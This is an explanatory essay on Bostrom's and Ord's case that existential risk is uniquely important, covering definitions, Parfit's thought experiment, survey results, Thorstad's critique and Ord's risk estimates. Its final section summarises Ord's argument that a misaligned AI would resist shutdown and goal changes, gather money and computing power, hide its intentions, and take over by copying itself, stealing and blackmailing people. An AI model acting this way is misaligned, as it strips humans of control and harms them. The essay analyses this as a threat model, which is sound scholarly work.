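# Bostrom and Ord's case that existential risk is uniquely important

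## What makes a risk existential and not only catastrophic

An existential risk is the risk of an event that would end humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential, meaning the range of good futures open to humanity and its descendants. Such an event is called an existential catastrophe. Extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent collapse of civilization or a terrible regime that never ended would also count.

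The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002) and reworked his scheme in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The philosopher Toby Ord brought the idea to general readers in *The Precipice* (2020). By his own account, Ord came to it reluctantly, because he had worked on global health and poverty and the far future at first seemed abstract beside present suffering. Times Higher Education, in *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers*, traces the book back to his doctorate under the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, whose work Bostrom also draws on.

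Bostrom and Ord both hold that an existential catastrophe would be worse than any other disaster mainly because it would destroy humanity's future. This claim assumes that humanity could recover from some disasters, however many people they killed, but not from others. The three texts define these two kinds of disaster slightly differently.

### Bostrom's grid of 2002

In 2002, Bostrom classified risks by scope, intensity and probability. Scope is the size of the group in danger and can be personal, local or global. Intensity is either endurable or terminal. People recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to cope with its effects. A terminal disaster annihilates its victims or cripples them so badly that they can never again live the sort of life they aspire to. Examples can be death or life imprisonment for one person, or genocide for a people. Scope and intensity together give six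 categories of risk, and existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom's definition excludes many terrible events. He classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as a global endurable risk because humanity could eventually recover, even though it would be horrific, and terminal for the groups it persecuted. He puts a world war fought with conventional weapons in the same category, along with a worldwide dark age, provided that it passes. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk either, because it might be terminal for the cities under attack but would not permanently thwart humanity's potential. The effects of an all-out war between the United States and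 the Soviet Union, however, might have lasted long enough for it to qualify.

A catastrophe can be existential even if nobody dies. Bostrom imagines a religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world, uses surveillance or mind control to make its government proof against revolt, and permanently ends technological development. By the same reasoning, the Reich would be an existential catastrophe if it lasted forever. In these cases the classification depends on how long the outcome lasts, and the number of deaths may not settle it.

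Bostrom treats the remaining measure, probability, as subjective. It is the degree of belief that a reasonable person should have in an outcome, given the evidence available at the time. Before the first atomic test, some of the people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because nobody could rule out that outcome at the time. In his 2013 paper, he compares the situation to an empty cave, which is unsafe to enter for anyone who cannot tell whether a lion lives there. He also warns against very small estimates. If an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake is probably far greater, and most of the real risk may come from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

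### The four classes of 2013

The 2002 article sorted existential catastrophes into four types by how they would unfold, with names that echo T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". A bang is sudden extinction, by accident or design. In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of beings with greatly enhanced minds, bodies and lifespans. A shriek is a posthuman world that realizes only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises but changes slowly and irrevocably until the things people value have almost disappeared.

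Bostrom replaced both the grid and the names in 2013. Scope now covers time as well as space. Above "global" he added "trans-generational", for harms that reach numerous generations, and "pan-generational", for harms that reach all or almost all of them. Severity became imperceptible, endurable or crushing, where crushing means death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. An existential risk is at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity. The new grid shows permanence on an axis, whereas the old one included it in the meaning of "terminal".

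Bostrom defines the new classes in terms of "technological maturity", the point where economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. Human extinction counts as an existential catastrophe if it comes before that point. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never gets there, because civilization collapses and never recovers, progress levels off, or collapse and recovery alternate forever. Bostrom thinks that humanity would probably rebuild even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent one needs to explain what would prevent recovery. In 2002 he had suggested that recovery might fail because the easily mined coal, oil and minerals would already be gone.

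In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", so only a small part of the possible value is ever realized. One of Bostrom's examples is a rich and capable civilization of machines that lack consciousness, so no one is there to enjoy the wealth. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but later events permanently ruin them.

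The revision regrouped risks as well as renaming the categories. The old "whimpers" included both a wasteful race to colonize space and conquest by aliens in the distant future. The colonization race now falls under flawed realization, because the fault is already present when humanity reaches maturity and people alive today might still do something about it. Alien conquest falls under subsequent ruination, a class Bostrom advises readers not to worry about, since the present generation can affect it only by getting humanity safely to maturity.

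The classes do not fit the grid neatly in the case of a civilization on a plateau. Its members might live somewhat better than people do today, with no fall in their quality of life. Their condition is "crushing" only by comparison with the lives that mature technology would have allowed. A reader who measures harm against the present will find this the hardest case to accept.

### Whose future, and who judges it

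"Humanity" in these definitions is broader than *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom uses it to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, because the biological concept of a species may not correspond to anything worth valuing. If people changed, through evolution or their own technology, until they no longer belonged to the present species, that would not necessarily be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. A permanent barrier to any such change could itself be an existential catastrophe. The definition also doesn't require humanity to survive forever. If humanity realized a reasonably large part of its potential and then died out because the universe had run out of usable energy, Bostrom would call that an existential success.

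An observer could in principle establish that humanity had died out early, or had stopped short of technological maturity, without deciding whether this was bad. Bostrom's other two classes of existential risk, flawed realization and subsequent ruination, require a value judgement, because nobody can call a future dismally flawed without some view of what a good one contains. Bostrom expects general agreement that a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technology lying unused, would be a failure. Other cases depend on disputed questions, such as how many people there should be or how far human nature should change. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, there would still be an existential risk, because they might choose a future that only looked good at the moment of choice.

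The descriptive classes also have a drawback. Extinction before maturity automatically counts as an existential catastrophe, even on theories of value on which it is fairly benign. Bostrom says outright that it is not true by definition that existential catastrophes are bad, so classifying an event as one does not settle whether it is bad.

### Ord's shorter definition

Ord defines existential risks as those that threaten the destruction of humanity's "longterm potential". He sorts the catastrophes by the kind of future they make permanent: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilization is intact but in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). Like Bostrom, he sets aside "new dark ages". He also uses "humanity" broadly. In a passage that Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about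 humanity* quotes, he explains that he does not mean to leave out other animals, the environment or successors to *Homo sapiens*.

Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, compared the two definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) and judged them essentially equivalent. Ord doesn't mention extinction separately because a species that has died out has lost its potential. The two lists of forms an existential catastrophe can take match less closely. A civilization that stays comfortable but never advances further is a clear case of Bostrom's permanent stagnation, but it fits poorly with Ord's description of a terrible form with little or no value.

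Both definitions depend on the word "potential", and Greaves shows that its most obvious reading fails. Suppose potential means the best future still possible, and a worldwide dictatorship will almost certainly last until humanity dies out but has a 1% chance of falling. Humanity could still reach the best future, so on this reading it has lost none of its potential, which seems plainly wrong.

Her remedy is expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. An event C is an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future:

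E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

E(now) is the expected value before the event, E(C) is the expected value if C happens, and E(X) is the expected value if humanity dies out at once and painlessly. The fraction α has no exact value; Greaves mentions 90% but also finds 50% reasonable. If a free future is worth 100, and extinction and lasting dictatorship are both worth 0, the takeover leaves an expected value of 1. It therefore removes 99% of what was at stake and counts as existential despite the chance of escape.

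In applying the formula, Greaves prefers to count only the changes an event would bring about, not what it merely reveals. If the dictators have secretly made their rule permanent and the public later finds out, the discovery is terrible news, but the catastrophe happened earlier. She also describes a sadist who creates an astronomical number of tortured people within one century. Life then returns to normal, but the loss of expected value could equal that of extinction. To exclude this case, a definition must require the loss to be permanent. Bostrom's definition states this condition, and Ord makes clear in his discussion that he intends it.

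### Global catastrophic risk

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover from it. The usual threshold comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, which hosted a companion site for the book, a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake, is too small to qualify. One with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, qualifies even if some region escapes unharmed. The editors saw no need to set a cut-off between those points. Seth Baum's review of the volume (2009) uses a simpler rule, taking the upper figures as the threshold.

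Global catastrophes are defined by how much damage they do and existential ones by permanence, so neither category contains the other. A pandemic that killed 10 million people would be a global catastrophe but fall far short of an existential one. Conversely, *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that a lasting totalitarian regime, which would be an existential catastrophe, might come to power with too little bloodshed or economic loss to count as a global one.

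However, existential catastrophes may not be the only events with permanent effects. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that lesser events can also have effects that persist on astronomical timescales, for instance by fixing which values or institutions prevail.

### No second attempt

Existential risks differ from other catastrophic risks in how people can manage them, as well as in how bad they are. Societies have learned to handle fires, epidemics, car accidents and wars largely by suffering them, assessing the damage and changing their rules. Bostrom argued in 2002 that this method cannot work for existential risks, because after the first failure nobody is in a position to do better. People therefore have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong. Ord draws the same conclusion and adds that humanity must avoid every such catastrophe across its entire future.

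The argument is clearest for extinction, but it also applies to other existential risks. The subjects of a permanent dictatorship might understand exactly which mistake led to it, but they could not act on what they had learned.

Experience is still useful. Bostrom notes that impacts by smaller meteors help scientists estimate the odds of a species-destroying one, but that most of the serious risks have no such precedent. People can also learn from near misses, if they hear of them. In October 1962, an American warship was dropping depth charges on a Soviet submarine near Cuba when the submarine's captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer consented. On any of the three other submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough, but this one happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Ord, who tells the story, notes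 that it came to light only recently, so for decades hardly anyone could have learned from it.

Societies can forget the lessons even of disasters that recur. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), Ord says that trial and error works only while people still feel the sting of the last error, perhaps for a couple of election cycles or sometimes generations. After that, the political will to pay for defences fades, as it had before COVID-19, although experts had predicted such an event. Learning from once-in-a-century pandemics is therefore slow and patchy, but learning from an existential catastrophe is impossible.

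Institutions have the same weakness, since they developed in response to other kinds of danger. Bostrom doubts that existing moral norms or national security policies will work for existential risks, and he suspects that human fear is badly calibrated to a threat no one has ever witnessed.

Incentives add to the problem because safety from existential risk is a global public good. Everyone benefits from it, including those who paid nothing, so each country has reason to leave the cost to others. Many global problems share this feature, but Bostrom added in 2013 that most of the people who benefit from existential safety have not been born. Even a world government would capture only the small share of the benefit that goes to people now alive, and future people have no way to pay for more protection, though they might gladly do so.

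Bostrom concedes that acting on foresight has its own dangers. Few institutions can reliably get their precautions right the first time. Governments could use speculative threats to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or curbs on civil liberties, and he thinks clumsy attempts at prevention could easily increase existential risk.

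## Why losing the future is held to be worse than losing most people

Precautions against existential risk cost money and can backfire, so the case for them depends on how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than a disaster humanity could recover from. Bostrom and Ord base their answer on a comparison Parfit made in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is clearly the best outcome and extinction the worst, but he asked whether the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between that war and extinction. He expected most people to say yes, and the first difference does account for nearly all the deaths. With about 8 billion people alive today, the 99% war would kill roughly 7.9 billion, and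 killing the survivors as well would add only 80 million.

Parfit nevertheless thought the gap between the 99% war and extinction "very much greater" than the gap between peace and the 99% war. In the passage Bostrom quotes, Parfit observes that civilization began only a few thousand years ago, while the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion. If all of that possible history took a day, everything so far would take a fraction of a second. Extinction would prevent the rest of this history, which the 99% war would only interrupt.

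This reasoning assumes that the 80 million survivors could rebuild. The philosopher David Thorstad states this assumption when he retells the story in *High Risk, Low Reward*, a blog post about his paper of the same name. He says that civilization could recover from the 99% war and probably would. If it could not, that war would also be an existential catastrophe, and the big gap would be between peace and the war.

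If recovery is possible but not certain, the comparison depends on how likely it is. Suppose the survivors of a war that kills 99% of people have a 90% chance of recovering. Leaving the immediate deaths aside, the war destroys a tenth of humanity's expected future, and killing the survivors would destroy the remaining nine tenths. At a 50% chance of recovery, the two losses are equal. Parfit's conclusion therefore holds only if recovery is likely, and a thought experiment can't establish that, because it depends on facts about food, fuel and surviving knowledge.

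### How people judge the comparison

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's question to the public. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered its toll from 99% to 80%, to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst were then asked which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dying or that between 80% dying and extinction. Among the British participants who read the plain version and gave that ranking, only 50 out of 213 agreed with Parfit that the second difference was greater.

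To find out why, the researchers gave other participants altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people sterile but alive. In a third, the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, they said that if anyone survived, humanity would have a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way". The table gives the share who agreed with Parfit, out of those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

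| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first among causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect the long run. Most of the results fit this explanation, although in the US sample the sterilization version's effect fell just short of statistical significance. In both countries, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with Parfit.

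It is less clear that most people would adopt his view if they thought harder. The reminder spelled out which consideration to weigh, and half of the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed with him. The utopian version also stated that humanity would recover from the 80% catastrophe, so some of the jump in agreement may have come from removing doubts about recovery.

People who think extinction would be very bad may still not want to put its prevention first. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans to rank eight goals for society. Preventing extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach about 30% for prevention to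 become the top priority. A short lesson in expected value did not change participants' priorities. Popular opinion cannot show that Parfit was wrong, but it does mean that his followers need an argument rather than an appeal to shared intuition.

### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom makes that argument with a calculation. He assumes that a life of a given length and quality has the same positive value whenever someone lives it, that two such lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference whether the person already exists. On this impersonal view, good lives that never come to exist count as a loss.

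His most cautious estimate leaves out space travel and digital minds. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, and the planet stays habitable for a billion years, the future holds 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10^−8. Reducing existential risk by that amount is therefore worth

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives,

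or a hundred million.

Bostrom's larger estimates allow for expansion into space. If future minds run mainly on computers, he puts the minimum at 10^52 lives of ordinary length. He gives this figure only a 1% chance of being right and considers a cut in risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. The version of the paper on his website values this cut at 10^20 lives, but his own inputs multiply to 10^30, so the published figure understates what his assumptions imply. He says one might argue that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain, and either figure would support that argument.

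The smaller estimate is enough for the argument and relies on much less speculation. A critic can reject the argument by denying either that lives which never begin are a loss, or that a small cut in risk raises the chance of humanity lasting the whole billion years by a corresponding amount.

### Lives that never begin

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for people who exist or will exist anyway. If humanity died out, the 10^16 people in Bostrom's calculation would never exist, so extinction would not deprive them of anything. Extinction would still be terrible, because it would kill everyone alive, but it would be worse than Parfit's 99% war only by 80 million deaths and whatever else the survivors lost.

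Raising the estimate of the future population does not overcome this objection, because if lives that never begin have zero weight, multiplying by 10^52 still gives zero. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, treats neutrality about creating happy people as one of the few objections that might succeed even if the future population would be astronomically large. The public seems undecided. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

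Person-affecting views have a difficulty of their own, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. Suppose a government adopts an energy policy that leaves the world poor in 2200 and also changes which couples meet and which children they have. The people of 2200 would not have existed under a different policy, so on a strict person-affecting view the policy harms none of them. Many people find this conclusion hard to accept.

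Someone who holds a person-affecting view can still support spending heavily to prevent catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies doing more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They think democratic governments cannot rely on longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter most, because it would justify reducing existential risk even if this required extreme sacrifices from people now alive. Bostrom himself takes the standpoint of existing people in a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligent AI.

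However, these arguments do not preserve Bostrom and Ord's distinction between existential catastrophes and other disasters. If only present people count, a pandemic that kills a billion of them is much the same kind of disaster whether or not humanity later recovers. But Bostrom notes that mature technology might allow people to live almost indefinitely, in which case the distant future could matter a great deal even on a person-affecting view. That helps his case only to the extent that people who exist anyway would live to benefit.

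### Grounds that do not count future lives

Besides the calculation, Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who in 1989 described the future of humanity as a vast project, or a network of overlapping projects, shared by people across the world. It includes the search for knowledge, the effort to build a more just society, the continuation of particular cultures, and the hope that one's grandchildren will have grandchildren. Adams thought that people owe this project some loyalty, and that even beings from another planet who understood it would owe it respect. A recoverable disaster would interrupt the project, but an existential catastrophe would end or permanently cripple it. This explains why extinction might be so much worse than the 99% war, without assuming that creating more happy people makes the world better.

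Duties to the past are another reason to protect the future. Earlier generations worked for thousands of years on what people now enjoy, and Bostrom suggests that the living may be custodians who should pass this inheritance on. He also argues by analogy that if a large genocide is no less wrong than a small one, killing everyone is presumably wrong too. This is a reason to condemn the destruction of humanity, but it does not show that killing the last 1% of people is worse than killing the first 99%.

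In *The Precipice*, Ord gives five grounds for concern. An existential catastrophe would harm people alive today, destroy the future, and betray the past by breaking a partnership between generations. Ord also treats humanity as a single agent that can have virtues and vices, so gambling away its future would show a lack of prudence and patience. Finally, he argues that if there is no other intelligent life, the loss of humanity would leave nobody who could understand the universe or act for moral reasons.

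Some of these ideas are familiar outside philosophy. In surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and the duty to protect future generations. The pain of those who would die also ranked near the top, but that reason applies almost as much to a catastrophe with survivors.

None of these grounds gives a number for the value of preventing extinction. Loyalty to the human project may be a serious reason to prevent it, but cannot show that cutting the risk by 10^−8 outweighs saving a million people today. Bostrom accepts that the priority of reducing existential risk may vary substantially between moral theories. Adams's argument alone makes preventing extinction one important duty among several, and the claim that it outweighs almost everything else has to come from the arithmetic.

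### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad accepts the impersonal view for the sake of argument but questions the calculation. Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries in a row to enjoy the billion years in Bostrom's estimate. If the risk is the same in every century, the chance of surviving that long exceeds 10^−8 only when the risk per century is below about two in a million. Ord's estimate for the present century is 1 in 6, nearly 100,000 times higher. An apparently tiny increase in humanity's chance of lasting the full billion years would therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century, and people alive today have little control over the risk in far-off centuries.

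Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* works this out in a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Each century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing has any value after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The paper uses a risk of 20% in its examples. At Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, the formula gives 5v, so the expected value of the future is only that of five centuries.

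Suppose someone removes a tenth of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by one sixtieth. Survival secures the value of this century and an expected 5v afterwards, or 6v in total, and a sixtieth of that is 0.1v. The result is the same at any other starting level of risk, because removing a tenth of a higher risk prevents more danger but protects a future with a lower expected value. In this model, a higher estimate of the risk therefore doesn't strengthen the case for reducing it.

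In Bostrom's example, a billion people each live for a century, so v is a billion lives. Cutting this century's risk by 10^−8 would then save an expected 60 lives, rather than the hundred million Bostrom calculated.

A tenth of a century of human life is still an immense benefit. But removing a tenth of all existential risk would also be an immense achievement, and smaller reductions would be worth proportionately less. In Thorstad's example, an action that removes a trillionth of the risk would be worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

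He also considers more generous versions of the model. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v. If it grows with the square of the time, the cut is worth 4.5v. If it grows with the cube, as it might if settlers spread through space in every direction, the cut is worth 60.5v. Growth makes the cut more valuable, but at this level of risk humanity will probably die out before most of the growth happens. Even an action that lowered a 20% risk by a tenth in every century would be worth only about 0.56v.

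### Existential security

The argument changes greatly if the danger is temporary. Ord aims for existential security, a lasting state of low existential risk. He sees the present as unusually dangerous because humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, and he hopes that its wisdom can catch up.

Ord puts the risk from natural causes such as asteroids at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Suppose that humanity, if it survives this century, lowers its total risk to that level. Survival would then secure about 10,000v, so removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth a sixtieth of that, or about 167v. This is more than 1,600 times what the same action was worth before.

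Thorstad agrees that this assumption, which he calls the time of perils hypothesis after a phrase of Carl Sagan's, could rescue the case, but only if the dangerous period is short. He compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first person should do everything possible to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left. If the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 1 in 10,000 afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v when the period lasts two centuries, 27v when it lasts ten, and only 0.1v when it lasts fifty.

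There is little evidence that risk will fall this far. Thorstad finds that Ord says little about how greater wisdom would arise or how it would reduce risk so much. Political unity would help, since a world government would care about everyone's safety, but several countries each have at least 5% of the world's population. Uniting the world would therefore multiply what such a country has at stake by at most twenty, but risk must fall about 1,700-fold, from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10,000.

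Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give a theoretical economic argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* that risk may rise at first and later decline. Faster technological development can bring safety technologies sooner, and a richer society is willing to pay more for safety. Thorstad objected that an earlier version, by Aschenbrenner, assumed societies would allocate resources optimally, although countries tend to underpay for safety that benefits everyone.

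Bostrom gives other reasons to expect low risk once humanity reaches technological maturity. Self-sustaining space colonies would protect against any disaster confined to one planet, few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers could help people foresee threats. These are reasons to think a mature civilization would be safe, but they don't show how soon humanity could become one. Thorstad doubts that early colonies would offer much protection from engineered pandemics or hostile AI, which could spread between planets. He leaves aside the possibility that AI might end the dangerous period, because it raises too many questions for one paper.

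Replies to Thorstad have come largely from blogs and forums. Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked whether any leading longtermist had answered Thorstad more formally, and one respondent pointed to a forum comment by Carl Shulman. Matthew Rendall, in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues that a constant risk is the wrong model for some dangers. Nuclear weapons threaten humanity for as long as they exist, but the arrival of superintelligent AI may be a single transition, after which that danger largely passes. Rendall puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%, and admits that this is a subjective judgement.

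The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that Thorstad cannot dismiss the hypothesis that risk will fall by showing that it is unproven or even unlikely, since a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. In the example above, giving 1% credence to the fall in risk and 99% to constant risk makes the cut worth about 1.8v instead of 0.1v. Rendall's 5% would raise it to about 8.4v. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar point in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, arguing that one must think it almost impossible that risk will ever fall close to zero to cancel the enormous value of a long future.

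Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, answers that assigning the hypothesis a 1% probability requires an argument. Anyone can invent scenarios with huge stakes, such as a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever, and most deserve a negligible probability. The version of the hypothesis that supports the largest estimates combines several strong claims: risk is very high now, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and it will then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years.

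Yetter-Chappell replied that it is far more credible that risk will fall than that carols will be endless. The comparison seems unfair, because people want to survive and can work towards it. A credence of just 0.06% that risk will fall to 1 in 10,000 would double the value of the cut in the example, and it is hard to be confident that the true chance of such a fall is lower than that.

Humanity would have to be much safer to last Bostrom's billion years. At a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, it would last about a million years on average. Even at 1 in ten million, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting the full billion. Ord's estimate of natural risk alone is far above that level, so humanity would have to overcome the dangers it creates and also protect itself from nearly all natural ones.

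## Ord's 1-in-10 estimate for AI and how it compares with others

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave his best guess at the chance that each threat would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He attributed nearly all the risk to human activity.

| Threat | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
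| Other risks from human activity, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

In Ord's estimates, unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity want, makes up more than half of the total existential risk. It is a hundred times as great a risk as nuclear war.

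The evidence behind the rows varies greatly. Astronomers think they have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, and none is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Natural risk as a whole can be judged from humanity's track record, as Ord explains in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural risk were 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion, so the true risk must be far lower. Smarter-than-human AI has no track record, and Ord calls the case for existential risk from it the most speculative of any major risk in his book.

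### How Ord reached 1 in 10

Ord multiplies two probabilities to get his 10% estimate for AI. He gives about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity will lose control of its future.

The 50% follows expert opinion. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, a piece drawn from the book, cites a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers. On average they gave a 50% chance that by 2061 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But Ord reports in a footnote that some participants answered a question about occupations instead of tasks, and their date was 2138. That is outside his hundred-year window, so the change in wording alone puts the chance within that window below half.

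Ord bases the 20% mainly on an argument. Humans, rather than chimpanzees, control the Earth's future because of their mental abilities. If people built something more capable than themselves, they would therefore have to keep it obedient or give it goals that matched their own. Ord thinks human values are too complex to write down, and nobody yet knows how to infer them fully from behaviour, so the system would probably pursue a flawed version of them. It would then have reason to stop anyone from switching it off or changing its goals, because either would make it less likely to achieve its current ones. It would also have reason to acquire money and computing power, which help with almost any goal, and to hide its intentions until people could no longer stop it.

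Ord sketches one way an AI system could take over without robots. It copies itself across the internet, hijacks millions of insecure computers, steals money, and then pays, persuades or blackmails people to act for it.

This makes a takeover conceivable, but it does not establish how likely it is. Ord also points out that people working on alignment (getting AI to share human goals) find the problem extremely difficult. In the 2016 survey, half the researchers put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-term outcome from human-level AI at 5% or more. Ord's 20% is more pessimistic than the estimates of many people in the field.

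Ord's figures already account for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks. If the world carried on mostly ignoring these risks, he would put the total at about 1 in 3. He halves it because he expects near misses and clearer signs of danger to provoke a response. A critic therefore can't justify a lower estimate just by pointing out that people will react.

Ord says his numbers give only the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that gives a rough range of about 3% to 30%, though the true figure could fall outside it. He told Wiblin and colleagues that even 2% was not very different from 10%, since a little evidence could move someone from one to the other and the right response would be much the same.

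### What "unaligned AI" includes

The book focuses on an AI system that seizes control, which Ord considers the most plausible existential risk from AI. He also mentions people gradually handing over power to AI systems, and the deliberate misuse of very powerful AI. The table has only one row for AI, and Ord does not make clear whether the 1 in 10 covers all three scenarios.

Ord's two-part calculation fits a sudden takeover and a slow handover equally well, because humanity loses control of its future in both. It fits less well with a dictator whose AI does exactly what he wants. That case might belong with the dystopias further down the table, and a virus that a terrorist designed with AI might belong under engineered pandemics. If the 1 in 10 covers only takeover by an AI system, Ord's figure for all the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe would be higher.

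### Fodor's objection

James Fodor, a critic of *The Precipice*, puts the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 2,000, 200 times lower than Ord's figure. He gives a 50% chance that AI able to outperform humans at essentially everything will arrive within a century. He gives each of three further steps a 10% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened: the AI gains the power to dominate humanity, it has a reason to do so, and the result is extinction or permanent domination.

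0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

Fodor and Ord agree about the chance that such AI will arrive. But Ord puts the chance that it would then cause an existential catastrophe at 20%, while Fodor puts it at 0.1%.

Fodor argues that intelligence alone does not bring power. Hitler and Stalin rose by winning loyalty and taking over existing institutions, which might be hard for a system without a body. He also objects that Ord's argument assumes an AI that maximizes a reward, whereas people often settle for what is good enough, and an AI might do the same. Finally, he argues that an intelligent agent could change its values, so bad initial values need not be permanent.

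The first two points are good reasons for doubt, but the third is weaker, since an AI whose values drifted would not necessarily hand power back. The three steps are also probably correlated. An AI with a strong reason to seize control would try harder to gain power and to keep it, so 10% for each step may be too low. At 50% each, Fodor's formula gives about 6%, which is close to Ord's estimate. Fodor says that nobody should take his numbers very seriously, and he complains that Ord's book does not show how Ord derived his. The two-part calculation partly answers that complaint, but the 20% is still a judgement.

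### Ord's later views

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that none of his estimates had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but found it unclear whether the risk had risen or fallen overall.

When Ord wrote the book, the leading AI systems were agents that learned to win games by trial and error, and his takeover scenario assumed a similar kind of system. Language models learn to predict text and are not inherently agents, so the scenario no longer applied directly. They were also trained on an enormous amount of text about human values, so the remaining problem was getting them to act on those values. Ord thought governments' new interest in AI was good for safety, but he worried about the race between Microsoft and Google.

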